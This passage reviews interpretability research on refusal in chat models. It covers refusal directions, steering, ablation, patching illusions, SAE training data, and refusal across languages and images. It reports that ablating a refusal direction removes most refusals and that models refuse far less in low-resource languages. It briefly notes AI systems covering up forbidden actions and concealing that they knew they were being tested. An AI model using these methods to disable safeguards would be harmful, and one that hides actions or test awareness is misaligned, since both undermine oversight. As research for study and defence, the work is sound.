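Two large interpretability teams have moved the other way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that their Google DeepMind team turned that year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that, if solved, would directly help make AI safe. Anthropic's team, which produced the attribution graphs, had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It has similarly shifted towards research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability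 team priorities update*).

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. AI systems, including Claude, have taken harmful actions and tried to cover up forbidden ones, and investigators need to know why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write.

One of the team's newer methods translates activations directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention this. For a refused request, a description might reveal that the model had registered a danger,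 which could be enough for a monitor. Someone who wanted to edit the connections that turned the danger into a refusal would still have to find them, because the description would not identify them.

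## Whether the model uses the feature that was found

Ablating the refusal direction stops most refusals in many chat models, so the direction can affect what those models write. This is weaker evidence that a model relies on the direction when nobody is interfering with it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims about a feature, which the table applies to refusal:

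| Claim | Meaning for a refusal feature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Its value differs between requests the model refuses and requests it answers | The difference appears again on new requests |
| Control | Changing its value changes how often the model refuses | Steering, with a record of the values reached |
| Sufficiency | The value it has on a refused request is enough to cause refusal elsewhere | Copying that value into a request the model answers |
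| Use | The model's ordinary refusals depend on it | Replacing its value on refused requests, or restoring it after an earlier edit |

Neither of the last two claims implies the other, though both are stronger than the first two. A feature may be enough to cause refusal but make no difference to most refusals, because another feature would have caused them anyway.

### Steering beyond the natural range

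A feature's natural range is the range of values it takes on unedited inputs. Suppose a feature's natural range is 0 to 15, and a later neuron computes $\max(0, f-20)$ from the feature's value $f$. The neuron outputs zero throughout that range. If a researcher steers the feature to 100, the neuron outputs 80 and may change the reply. If the reply changes for this reason, the researcher has controlled it through a connection that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

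Che and Li measured how far steering can push a latent beyond its natural range. They studied one that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B, which is more active on names the model doesn't recognise. Steering with it makes the model respond that it doesn't know the answer. On 400 questions about unfamiliar cities, films, songs and basketball players, the latent's score had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The published steering raises it to about 118.

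Steering need not be this extreme. Arditi and colleagues added the difference in means, which moves the average harmless request to the average harmful value along that direction, well within the natural range.

### Dormant pathways

Steering can also mislead at moderate values. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one input and copy some of its activations into a run on another. To patch along a single direction $v$ of length one, they change the receiving activation $a$ to match the source activation $a'$ along $v$ only:

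$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v\cdot a' - v\cdot a)\,v$$

The smallest example is a network that outputs its own input. For an input $x$, its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit passes the input on. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

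The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction works as well as the third unit. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the mixed direction uses that difference to switch on the second unit, which stays off for every input to this network. Someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network stores its input along the mixed direction.

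Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Their sentences mention two people, say that one of them gave something away, and stop just before the recipient's name. The model normally prefers the right name. The researchers searched for a direction along which patching from a sentence with the names in the opposite order would make the model prefer the wrong one. They searched once among the neurons of an MLP that an earlier circuit analysis had found unimportant for this task, and once in the residual stream just after it. The table shows the percentage of the model's margin in favour of the right name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

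| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP layer had none of the intended effect, but patching one direction in it had a large effect. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't reach later layers. Such parts are easy to find because the MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no influence on later layers. A search found an effective direction even after the researchers had replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. They suggest that dormant pathways also explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer does not appear to store.

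Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that such directions are part of how a network represents information, not illusions. They also argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction, which the output ignores, is a bad test because it rejects the third unit in the small network. When they remove that part from the third unit's direction, only 20% of the effect survives, and patching from 5 gives 1.8.

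Their figure depends on leaving the remaining piece at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole axis through that piece, which means rescaling it to length one, and the output is then 5. But the mixed direction also gives 5 this way. The small network has only one output number, so every direction that affects that number has the same connected axis. The network therefore can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from dormant ones. The GPT-2 results are better evidence that it can.

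Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, and call this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a task, so one component that removes half the margin would matter. Both groups doubt that the MLP direction explains the behaviour, but they disagree about whether its effect looked like a success.

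Refusal directions are less prone to this problem because researchers usually look for them in the residual stream. Every earlier component has to write to that stream at the last token, so no signal can bypass the patch there. A direction optimised among an MLP's neurons to control refusal would need the extra checks.

### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) raises a broader doubt by proving that, for almost every choice of the model's weights, steering with a difference in means produces an activation that no prompt produces. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, and each produces one activation at a given layer and token. These are isolated points in a continuous space, so an edited activation is very unlikely to land exactly on one of them. Even if someone chooses a steering vector that forces a match at one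 token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. To test what happens in practice, the researchers steered three models with up to about a billion parameters, using ten harmful prompts for the refusal direction. They then searched the whole vocabulary for tokens that would reproduce the steered activations. This method recovers the original prompt from unedited activations, but it failed at the first token for steered ones. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt. The steered activations were far from those of any token tried, but usually closer to those of the original token than to the alternatives.

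The theorem covers only exact matches, so it applies to tiny edits as well as huge ones. It would also apply to most experiments that copy a natural value into another prompt, since the rest of the activation still comes from the receiving prompt. It therefore can't show that a particular edit is misleading. To show that, researchers would need to know how far the edited activation is from natural ones and whether later layers process it normally. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of distance to future work.

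### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li's tests use only values that a feature takes on real inputs. They start with pairs of prompts, a target $c_1$ on which the behaviour is common and a matched comparison $c_0$ on which it is rarer. The feature's natural values on these prompts are $Z_1$ and $Z_0$. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the average behaviour on the prompts $c_i$ when the feature has the value $Z_j$. The natural contrast is the difference between the unedited prompts:

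$$\Delta = Y_{11}-Y_{00}$$

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison prompt, and removal copies the comparison's value into the target prompt. Che and Li divide the size of each effect by $\Delta$:

$$\rho_{\text{install}}=\frac{Y_{01}-Y_{00}}{\Delta},\qquad \rho_{\text{remove}}=\frac{Y_{11}-Y_{10}}{\Delta}$$

Downstream rescue starts by editing an earlier layer of the target run so that both the feature and the behaviour change. Researchers then restore the feature to $Z_1$ at a later layer, while leaving the earlier edit in place. If $Y_U$ is the average behaviour after the first edit and $Y_{U+R}$ the average after the restoration, the fraction recovered is

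$$\rho_{\text{rescue}}=\frac{Y_{U+R}-Y_U}{Y_{11}-Y_U}$$

The installation fraction measures sufficiency. For use, Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue fractions.

They applied these tests to a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the model's mean activations on unfamiliar and familiar names. They edited it at layer 15, on the last token of the name. The table shows how often the model abstained on 400 pairs of questions.

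| Prompt and edit | Abstentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | 120 | 30.00% |
| Familiar name, unfamiliar value installed | 280 | 70.00% |
| Unfamiliar name | 299 | 74.75% |
| Unfamiliar name, familiar value copied in (removal) | 287 | 71.75% |
| Unfamiliar name, edit at layer 12 | 249 | 62.25% |
| The same, with the direction restored at layer 15 | 262 | 65.50% |

The natural contrast is 74.75 − 30 = 44.75 percentage points. Installation raises abstention by 40 points, or 0.89 of that contrast, while removal lowers it by only 3 points, or 0.07. The edit at layer 12 causes a 12.5-point loss and the restoration recovers 3.25 points of it, so rescue is 0.26. The direction's natural value is nearly enough to produce abstention, but abstention hardly depends on it at this token.

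*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how such a gap can arise. If either of two signals is enough for abstention, adding one makes the model abstain, but removing one from a prompt that has both does nothing. If the model needs both signals, adding only one does nothing, but removing either one stops the abstention.

The installation and removal results for Llama resemble the either-or case. The weak rescue fits it less well, because restoring a signal that is enough by itself should have recovered nearly all the lost abstention. The edit at layer 12 may also have disrupted something else.

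### Results for latents, grammar and refusal

Che and Li repeated the published steering of the unknown-name latent in Gemma, which raised abstention from 33% to 79%. In a second experiment on 400 new questions, they set the latent at the name's last token to 15.5, near the top of its natural range. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2.

The drop from 46 to 1.5 points overstates the effect of using the smaller value, because the published steering also edits all the tokens after the name. Raising the latent to 118 at only one token increased abstention by 12 points. Comparing 12 points with 1.5 is fairer, and still supports the conclusion that most of the control comes from values the model never produces.

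A companion latent, which is more active on familiar names, did no better on a task that changed the name used for a thing but not the thing itself. Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used the common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name into the prompt with the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The helpful information was in the residual stream at that token, but not in the latent's value.

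Che and Li then ran the paired tests on both latents, on the corresponding direction in Gemma, and on a set of 147 grammar latents in Pythia 70M. Marks and colleagues had selected the grammar latents because they affect whether the model continues a phrase such as "The nurses" with "are" or "is".

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar set, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
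| Unfamiliar-name direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Unfamiliar-name direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unfamiliar-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Familiar-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

The grammar set does well on every test, including on nouns that were not used to select it. Random sets of the same size, chosen to be active as often as the grammar set, changed the model's preference by less than a tenth of the natural contrast. The tests can therefore succeed, but these results come from a very small model with a simple task, and the set covers six places in the network. It would be harder for a single latent for harmful requests in a chat model to do as well.

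The low figures for the two latents are uncertain because they come from only 148 pairs. The interval for installing the unfamiliar-name latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the data can't exclude a contribution of a third, but they make it unlikely that the latent accounts for most of the contrast.

How researchers write a value into the model also affects the result. For the grammar set, Che and Li first added the latents' decoder directions to the residual stream, then tried adjusting the stream until the SAE's encoder produced exactly the requested values. The second method matched those values far more closely, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take the whole stream as input, not the encoder's output, so matching the encoder's values doesn't guarantee a natural activation. An experiment that edits refusal latents could therefore fail because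 of the editing method, even if the latents are the right ones.

For refusal itself, Che and Li calculated a direction in Gemma 2 2B from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. They tested it on 100 new prompts, with these changes in the refusal rate:

| Edit | Where | Change in refusal, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Set to the average for refusals | One layer, last token of the prompt | +29 |
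| Set to the average for answers | One layer, last token of the prompt | −6 |
| Set to zero | One layer, last token of the prompt | −5 |
| Ablation | Every layer and token | −45 |

The 29-point increase shows that a refusal direction can cause refusal at a natural value. The steering of the name latent used extreme values, so it could not show the same for abstention. Che and Li used this experiment to check their method and do not report the increase as a fraction of a natural contrast. The experiment also concerns refusal on instruction, and a model that declines because the user told it to may use a different mechanism from one that declines to help with a bomb.

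### Why removal may have little effect

A model may use a feature even if removing it has little effect, because other parts of the model may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, then recorded how much each later layer contributed to the model's top prediction for the next word.

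When the researchers disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the model's preferred word also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The repair was incomplete on average, so disabling a layer still had some effect. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training, so dropout can't be the cause.

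Self-repair of this size would not be enough to explain the Llama result. If it offset 70% of the effect of removal, the 3 points that Che and Li measured would correspond to 10 points without repair, or 0.22 of the natural contrast. The effect of installation would still be four times as large. This estimate is rough because McGrath and colleagues measured the scores of single words after disabling whole layers, and a direction that affects abstention may behave differently. McGrath and colleagues list self-repair of features as an open question.

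The computation may also be spread over several tokens. By layer 15, attention heads may already have copied information about an unfamiliar name to later tokens, where an edit at the name can't change it. The refusal results fit this explanation. When Che and Li edited the direction at one layer and token, setting it to zero had almost the same effect as setting it to its average for answers. Ablating it at every layer and token had about nine times the effect of zeroing it in one place, so the number of places edited seems to matter much more than the exact value.

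If removing the direction at one token has little effect on refusal, that is evidence that refusal doesn't depend on the direction at that token alone. It doesn't show how much refusal depends on the direction elsewhere. Removing the direction everywhere can give stronger evidence that refusal depends on it, but this is a less precise test of whether the model uses the direction to refuse, because it also changes how the model processes every word of the prompt and writes every word of the reply.

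### Comparison with curve detectors

The evidence for curve detectors in InceptionV1 is strong, but it concerns what activates these neurons. *Curve Detectors*, the *Distill* article on them, uses "causality" in this sense, whereas Che and Li's "use" concerns what a neuron's activation then does to the output. The article's other claims, such as purity (that the neurons have no meaningful second function), are also about the neurons' responses. In Che and Li's terms, these claims make a very thorough case for association. A detector could satisfy all of them even if the network classified dogs and cars without using it.

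The researchers did push the neurons to extreme values, with some drawn curves activating a detector up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. But they did this by changing the image, so every earlier layer computed its activations in the usual way. The same objection is stronger against steering because steering bypasses the earlier layers.

The seven arguments also include some evidence of use, because later neurons for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors. These connections show that the network can pass the information on, but not how much a classification depends on it. Removing the detectors and measuring accuracy would test this more directly, but could underestimate that dependence. In the same layer, Gorton found curve features that no single neuron represents, and these could still supply later layers with information about curves after the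 known neurons were removed.

Researchers have installed and ablated refusal directions and counted the refusals that result, but they know much less about what activates these directions. To show that a refusal feature meets both standards, they would need to test its purity across ordinary text and install and remove it at natural values. The grammar set comes closest to Che and Li's standard, and the curve detectors come closest to the *Distill* standard.

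## Architecture and training data as causes of the differences

InceptionV1 and a chat model differ in both architecture and training data, so comparing only these two can't show whether refusal is harder to trace than curves because of attention, text, or the way developers teach it. Networks that resemble one in architecture and the other in training data help separate these causes.

### Four kinds of network

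Some versions of CLIP process images with a convolutional network. CLIP learned from images paired with text, not from 1000 categories. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to one subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character, and the written word "spider". The paper contrasts the Spider-Man neuron with an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces.

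Convolution therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning abstract features, and InceptionV1's more concrete features probably reflect its training. But CLIP's network is also larger and learned from different pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Abstract features also take more work to test. A researcher who showed the Spider-Man neuron only photographs would miss its response to text, the kind of response that led to the iPod mistake.

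Vision transformers are trained on images, as convolutional networks are, but their architecture is closer to that of language models. They cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer of three such models, and 6,600 latents that people labelled by hand. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the latents easier to interpret than raw neurons at every layer. If those neurons are entries of the residual stream, the rotation argument predicts this result, and the result is little evidence about neurons inside the MLPs.

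Some latents clearly come from the architecture. One in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. A convolutional filter slides across the image, so it can detect the corner wherever it falls. Other latents respond to a particular row, column or patch, because a transformer has to receive the position information that a convolutional grid provides automatically.

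Attention also complicates circuits in vision transformers, even though the data are images. With hundreds of patches per picture, tracing every interaction between them produces circuits too large for a person to read. The researchers therefore followed features along the residual stream and averaged each feature over all the patches. They scored the circuits with the faithfulness measure that Arora and colleagues used for grammar, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

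| Parts of the circuit | Model trained on category labels | DINOv2, trained on images alone | CLIP, trained on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| SAE latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

All three models are transformers, so the differences between columns suggest that training matters as well as architecture, although the models also learned from different images. Averaging over patches works for classifying a picture, but averaging over the words in a request could hide which of them combined to activate a harm feature.

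The four cases compare as follows:

| Network | Learned from | What researchers can read | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (InceptionV1) | Labelled photographs | Many neurons, and the weights between them | Neurons that respond to unrelated things |
| Convolutional (CLIP) | Images with text | Neurons for a subject in photographs, drawings and words | Testing a label across all these forms |
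| Transformer (vision) | Images | SAE latents, including curve detectors | Attention that changes with each image |
| Transformer (chat model) | Text, then example conversations | Directions and some latents | Changing attention, abstract features, and behaviour that developers chose |

Attention makes circuits hard to trace whether a model processes images or text, so this difficulty comes mainly from the architecture. Abstraction appears in a convolutional network once it learns from captions, so it comes mainly from the training. Neurons with several meanings occur in both architectures, though *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes them as more common in vision transformers than in convolutional networks.

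None of the four is a convolutional network that was trained on text and then taught to refuse. The closest substitute is RWKV v5, a recurrent language model. Marshall and colleagues controlled its refusals with a single direction, so such a direction evidently doesn't require a transformer's form of attention.

### Curve detectors and refusal across models

Olah and colleagues show curve detectors from four convolutional networks, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The same networks have high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, and help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Simple features also recurred in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks that the group trained from scratch.

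The vision transformers are a larger change in architecture, but one of them also has curve latents in its second layer. Each latent responds to a particular angle, and together they cover all angles, much like the family of curve neurons in InceptionV1. Curve detectors have thus appeared across different architectures and photograph subjects. But all these networks learned from natural images, where curves help in recognising almost anything.

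Any large collection of text describes violence, fraud and poisons, just as any large collection of images contains curves. Refusal is different because developers decide which requests a model should decline and how. Arditi and colleagues nevertheless found a working refusal direction in all 13 chat models they studied. This shows that the method works across families and sizes, but not that the models compute refusal in the same way. Olah and colleagues set a higher standard for universality, which is to find the same features connected by the same pattern of weights in each model. They warn that two correlated features, such as detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies, can still differ in important ways.

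In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) copied parts of the activations between matched requests to find out what information refusal depends on. In OLMo 3 7B, copying a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as copying a wider set of directions for moral content, while the model's moral judgments depended on more of that set. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal seemed to depend on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5 7B was unclear. Only OLMo received the full test, on 42 pairs of requests, so the differences between families are tentative. If they hold up, different properties of a request could activate the refusal direction in different models, and researchers would have to check the direction's label again in each model.

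### When refusal forms in training

Base models already refuse some harmful requests. In tests from 2024, three of them refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal direction caused refusals, and ablating it nearly eliminated them. This suggests that post-training strengthens a mechanism that pretraining built.

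One objection is that the training data of these "base" models probably included refusals written by an AI assistant. Both models came out after ChatGPT, whose replies had by then spread across the web. The developers of Qwen2, the next generation of Qwen, say that its pretraining data included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. A model trained on many refusals could refuse simply by predicting how similar conversations continue.

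LLaMA 1 7B, the third model, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, and ablation did not stop them. Steering often made it say that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Pythia 12B, trained on an older public collection of text, refused 13% of the requests. Assistant dialogue in the training data therefore can't explain all refusals by base models, though it may explain why refusal in the newer ones works so much like refusal in chat models. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could account for some of its difference from the newer models.

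Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transfer in the other direction, from base model to chat model. They took refusal directions from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, from its official chat version, and from Tulu 3, which another developer had fine-tuned from the same base. They then applied each direction to the official chat version:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
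|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 0% |
| Official chat version | 1% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect. A direction representing whether a statement is true, calculated in the same way, transferred from the base model with hardly any loss. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the model's representation of truth but changes its refusal direction.

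This doesn't contradict the 2024 tests. A chat model's direction may work in the base model because it is built from parts the base model already has, while the base model's own direction may lack something that post-training added. The row for Tulu 3 fits this explanation, since two developers trained the same base model on different data and got directions that partly substitute for each other. But adding the base model's direction to Tulu 3 raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, which complicates this explanation, although ablating the direction had no effect.

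Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for moral content and refusal across the released training stages of OLMo 3. By step 1,000 of pretraining, the moral-content directions had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with those at the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757 with those in the base model, and later stages left them there. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model. That is about twice the similarity expected between unrelated directions, so the base model had at most a weak precursor.

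Reblitz-Richardson contrasts 0.155 with 0.999 for moral content, but the 0.999 comes from comparing two stages of pretraining, while the 0.155 comes from comparing a base model with a chat model. The fairer comparison is between 0.155 and 0.757, which still supports the conclusion that post-training builds most of the refusal direction and only reorients the representation of moral content. Fine-tuning would produce a similar pattern if, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, it connects existing features for separate harms to a general one.

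Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that the chat model's new refusal direction is a combination of features that already existed in the base model. They trained an SAE on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, then used it on the chat version to find latents that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. A combination of 64 of these latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Ablating that combination suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the direction itself, and adding it made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. When they instead chose 64 latents by their activity in the base model, the combination was much less effective, and the two sets shared only 5 latents.

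On this account, fine-tuning changes when existing latents are active and doesn't need to create new ones. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because an SAE with 65,536 latents offers many directions to choose from, and Galichin and colleagues fitted the combination to the known refusal direction. Because the base model has no chat template, they also had to read the two models at different tokens, which could explain part of the difference between the two sets.

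### Why refusals might share a direction

The training examples may also explain why one direction controls so much of refusal. In many data sets, most refusals start with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) works out how this repetition affects the activations.

Suppose the last layer has the activation $h$ just before the reply, and each token $k$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $w_k$. The model gives token $k$ the probability $p_k$, which rises with $w_k\cdot h$. If the training example begins with the token $r$, the change to $h$ that most quickly makes $r$ more likely is proportional to

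$$w_r - \sum_k p_k\, w_k$$

If every refusal starts with "I", then $w_r$ is the same for every harmful request, and training pushes all their activations in similar directions. More varied openings would make those directions vary more. This is only a rough guide, because real training changes weights, not activations. But when Labunets took small training steps on refusals in OLMo 2 1B, the resulting changes pointed partly along the refusal direction.

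The released checkpoints of this model are consistent with the same explanation. The base model rarely refused, and ablation had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a working refusal direction, whose orientation changed little through the later stages.

Labunets then taught copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals, and compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations spread over more directions and ablating a single direction removed less of the refusal. Every copy had the same architecture, so the training text caused the difference. The experiment used one small model and an artificial task, and Labunets doesn't expect varied openings alone to protect a model. But the result suggests that the single direction arises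 partly from how developers write refusals, and that it may explain refusal less well in models trained on more varied ones.

### Web text and chats in sparse autoencoders

An SAE has its own training data, which can keep it from learning a feature that the model has. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile, a large collection of mostly web pages, books and articles, and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens.

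The SAEs scored similarly on the usual measures. On chats, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations, and the Pile SAE 75%. They differed much more on refusal. When the researchers tried to rebuild the refusal direction from a small number of latents, they needed more than 32 from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

That chat latent was active mainly on the marker tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Ablating its direction suppressed refusal slightly better than ablating the refusal direction. The closest latent in the Pile SAE was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to track mentions of harm, and ablating it was less effective. The researchers think this is because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, while text about harm is much more common, so an SAE with a limited number of latents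 gains little from using one for harmful instructions.

Two more SAEs were trained on the base version of Qwen to separate the effect of the training data from that of the model. The base-model SAE trained on chats rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. For this task, the text used to train the SAE mattered more than which version of the model supplied the activations.

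The experiment covers one very small model, with only one SAE for each combination of model and text. Paulo and Belrose found that a different random seed alone can change most of the latents an SAE learns, so a single pair of SAEs could differ by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the same pattern appears in both versions of Qwen. Galichin and colleagues' result also fits this pattern, because their SAE was trained on general text and even 64 of its latents only partly reconstructed the refusal direction.

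Searches for refusal latents are especially likely to fail with public SAEs trained on web pages, which contain few refusals. This problem did not arise with Gorton's SAEs for InceptionV1, because curves are common in photographs.

### One model in many languages

Comparing languages within one model keeps the architecture and weights fixed. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. They calculated a refusal direction from the English prompts and ablated it while the models processed the translations. Refusals fell sharply in every language where the models normally refused. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well, despite the different scripts.

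Models refused much less often in Yoruba, which has few digital resources. Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to how well models recognize harm. Refusal directions in different languages were roughly parallel, but outside English the activations for harmful and harmless prompts were often less clearly separated. A model can therefore have a refusal mechanism that works in every language but fail to activate it in some.

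Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B:

| Language | Harmful requests answered | The same, with the English direction added | English requests answered after ablating this language's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | Not reported | Nearly all |
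| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 93% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 33% |

Belarusian behaves much like English, but the directions from Bashkir and Tajik fail even in their own languages. Ablating the Bashkir direction should have raised the share of Bashkir requests answered, but it lowered the share from 88% to 72%. If a model answers harmful and harmless requests alike, the difference between their averages can contain little related to refusal. The English direction still partly worked when Ivanova added it, so the later steps that turn the signal into a refusal must be at least partly available in these languages.

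The most likely cause is that the safety training and pretraining text included little Bashkir or Tajik. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the model may also understand these languages poorly. Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as an answer, so confused or useless replies to harmful requests also raise the figure.

### From text to images

Many chat models now accept pictures, which an image network turns into extra tokens for the language model. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that a refusal direction calculated from text alone also works for images, within limits. When the researchers steered with the direction in most layers, models refused unsafe inputs more often than safe ones. Stronger steering blocked more unsafe inputs but also made the models refuse more safe ones, and Gemma 3's safety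 worsened at high strengths.

Adding a blank image to a request can also change how often a model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares replies to the same requests with and without a blank image. In three of five models, activation along the refusal direction, measured before the reply began, rose or fell with the refusal rate. In the other two it did not, so the image must have affected refusal in some other way. Even when the activation shifted the right way, it could misestimate the size of the change, as in MiMo-VL, where it predicted about twice the drop in refusals that the researchers observed.

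*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the change in activations caused by adding a harmless image had a positive cosine similarity with the text-based refusal direction in all 15 cases tested, with an average of 0.35 and a range from 0.17 to 0.65. Even a harmless image therefore moves activations partly along the direction that controls refusal, so a threshold set on text may be wrong for the same request with an image attached.

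## Editing safety features and testing whether an edit is local

Suppose a chat model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". A developer who has found a refusal feature could steer the model by changing its activations as it runs, an effect that lasts only while the steering is on. The developer could also edit the weights, which would change the model until someone altered them again. A third option is to train the model in advance so that a behaviour or some knowledge ends up in a known place.

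### What to measure

An edit is local if it changes the intended behaviour and leaves other behaviour as it was. Few edits meet this standard perfectly, so researchers have to measure how close an edit comes:

| Property | Question for the "kill" example | Typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the target | Does the model now answer this question, however the user words it? | Refusal rate, or the probability of the intended reply |
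| Side effects | Does it still refuse to help kill a person, and can it still do arithmetic? | Refusals of other requests, and general benchmarks |
| Size | How much of the model does the edit change? | Relative change in the activations, or number of components |
| Persistence | Does the change survive attacks and further training? | Jailbreaks and fine-tuning |

Research on editing facts has produced exact scores for the first two properties. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use scores that normally run from 0 to 1. If an edit raises the probability of the intended output from $p$ to $p'$, the rewrite score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

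$$\text{rewrite} = \frac{p'-p}{1-p}$$

The same formula applied to reworded prompts gives a paraphrase score. For a related prompt that the edit should not affect, let $q$ and $q'$ be the probabilities of the new output before and after. The neighbourhood score is

$$\text{neighbourhood} = 1-\frac{|q'-q|}{0.5+|q-0.5|}$$

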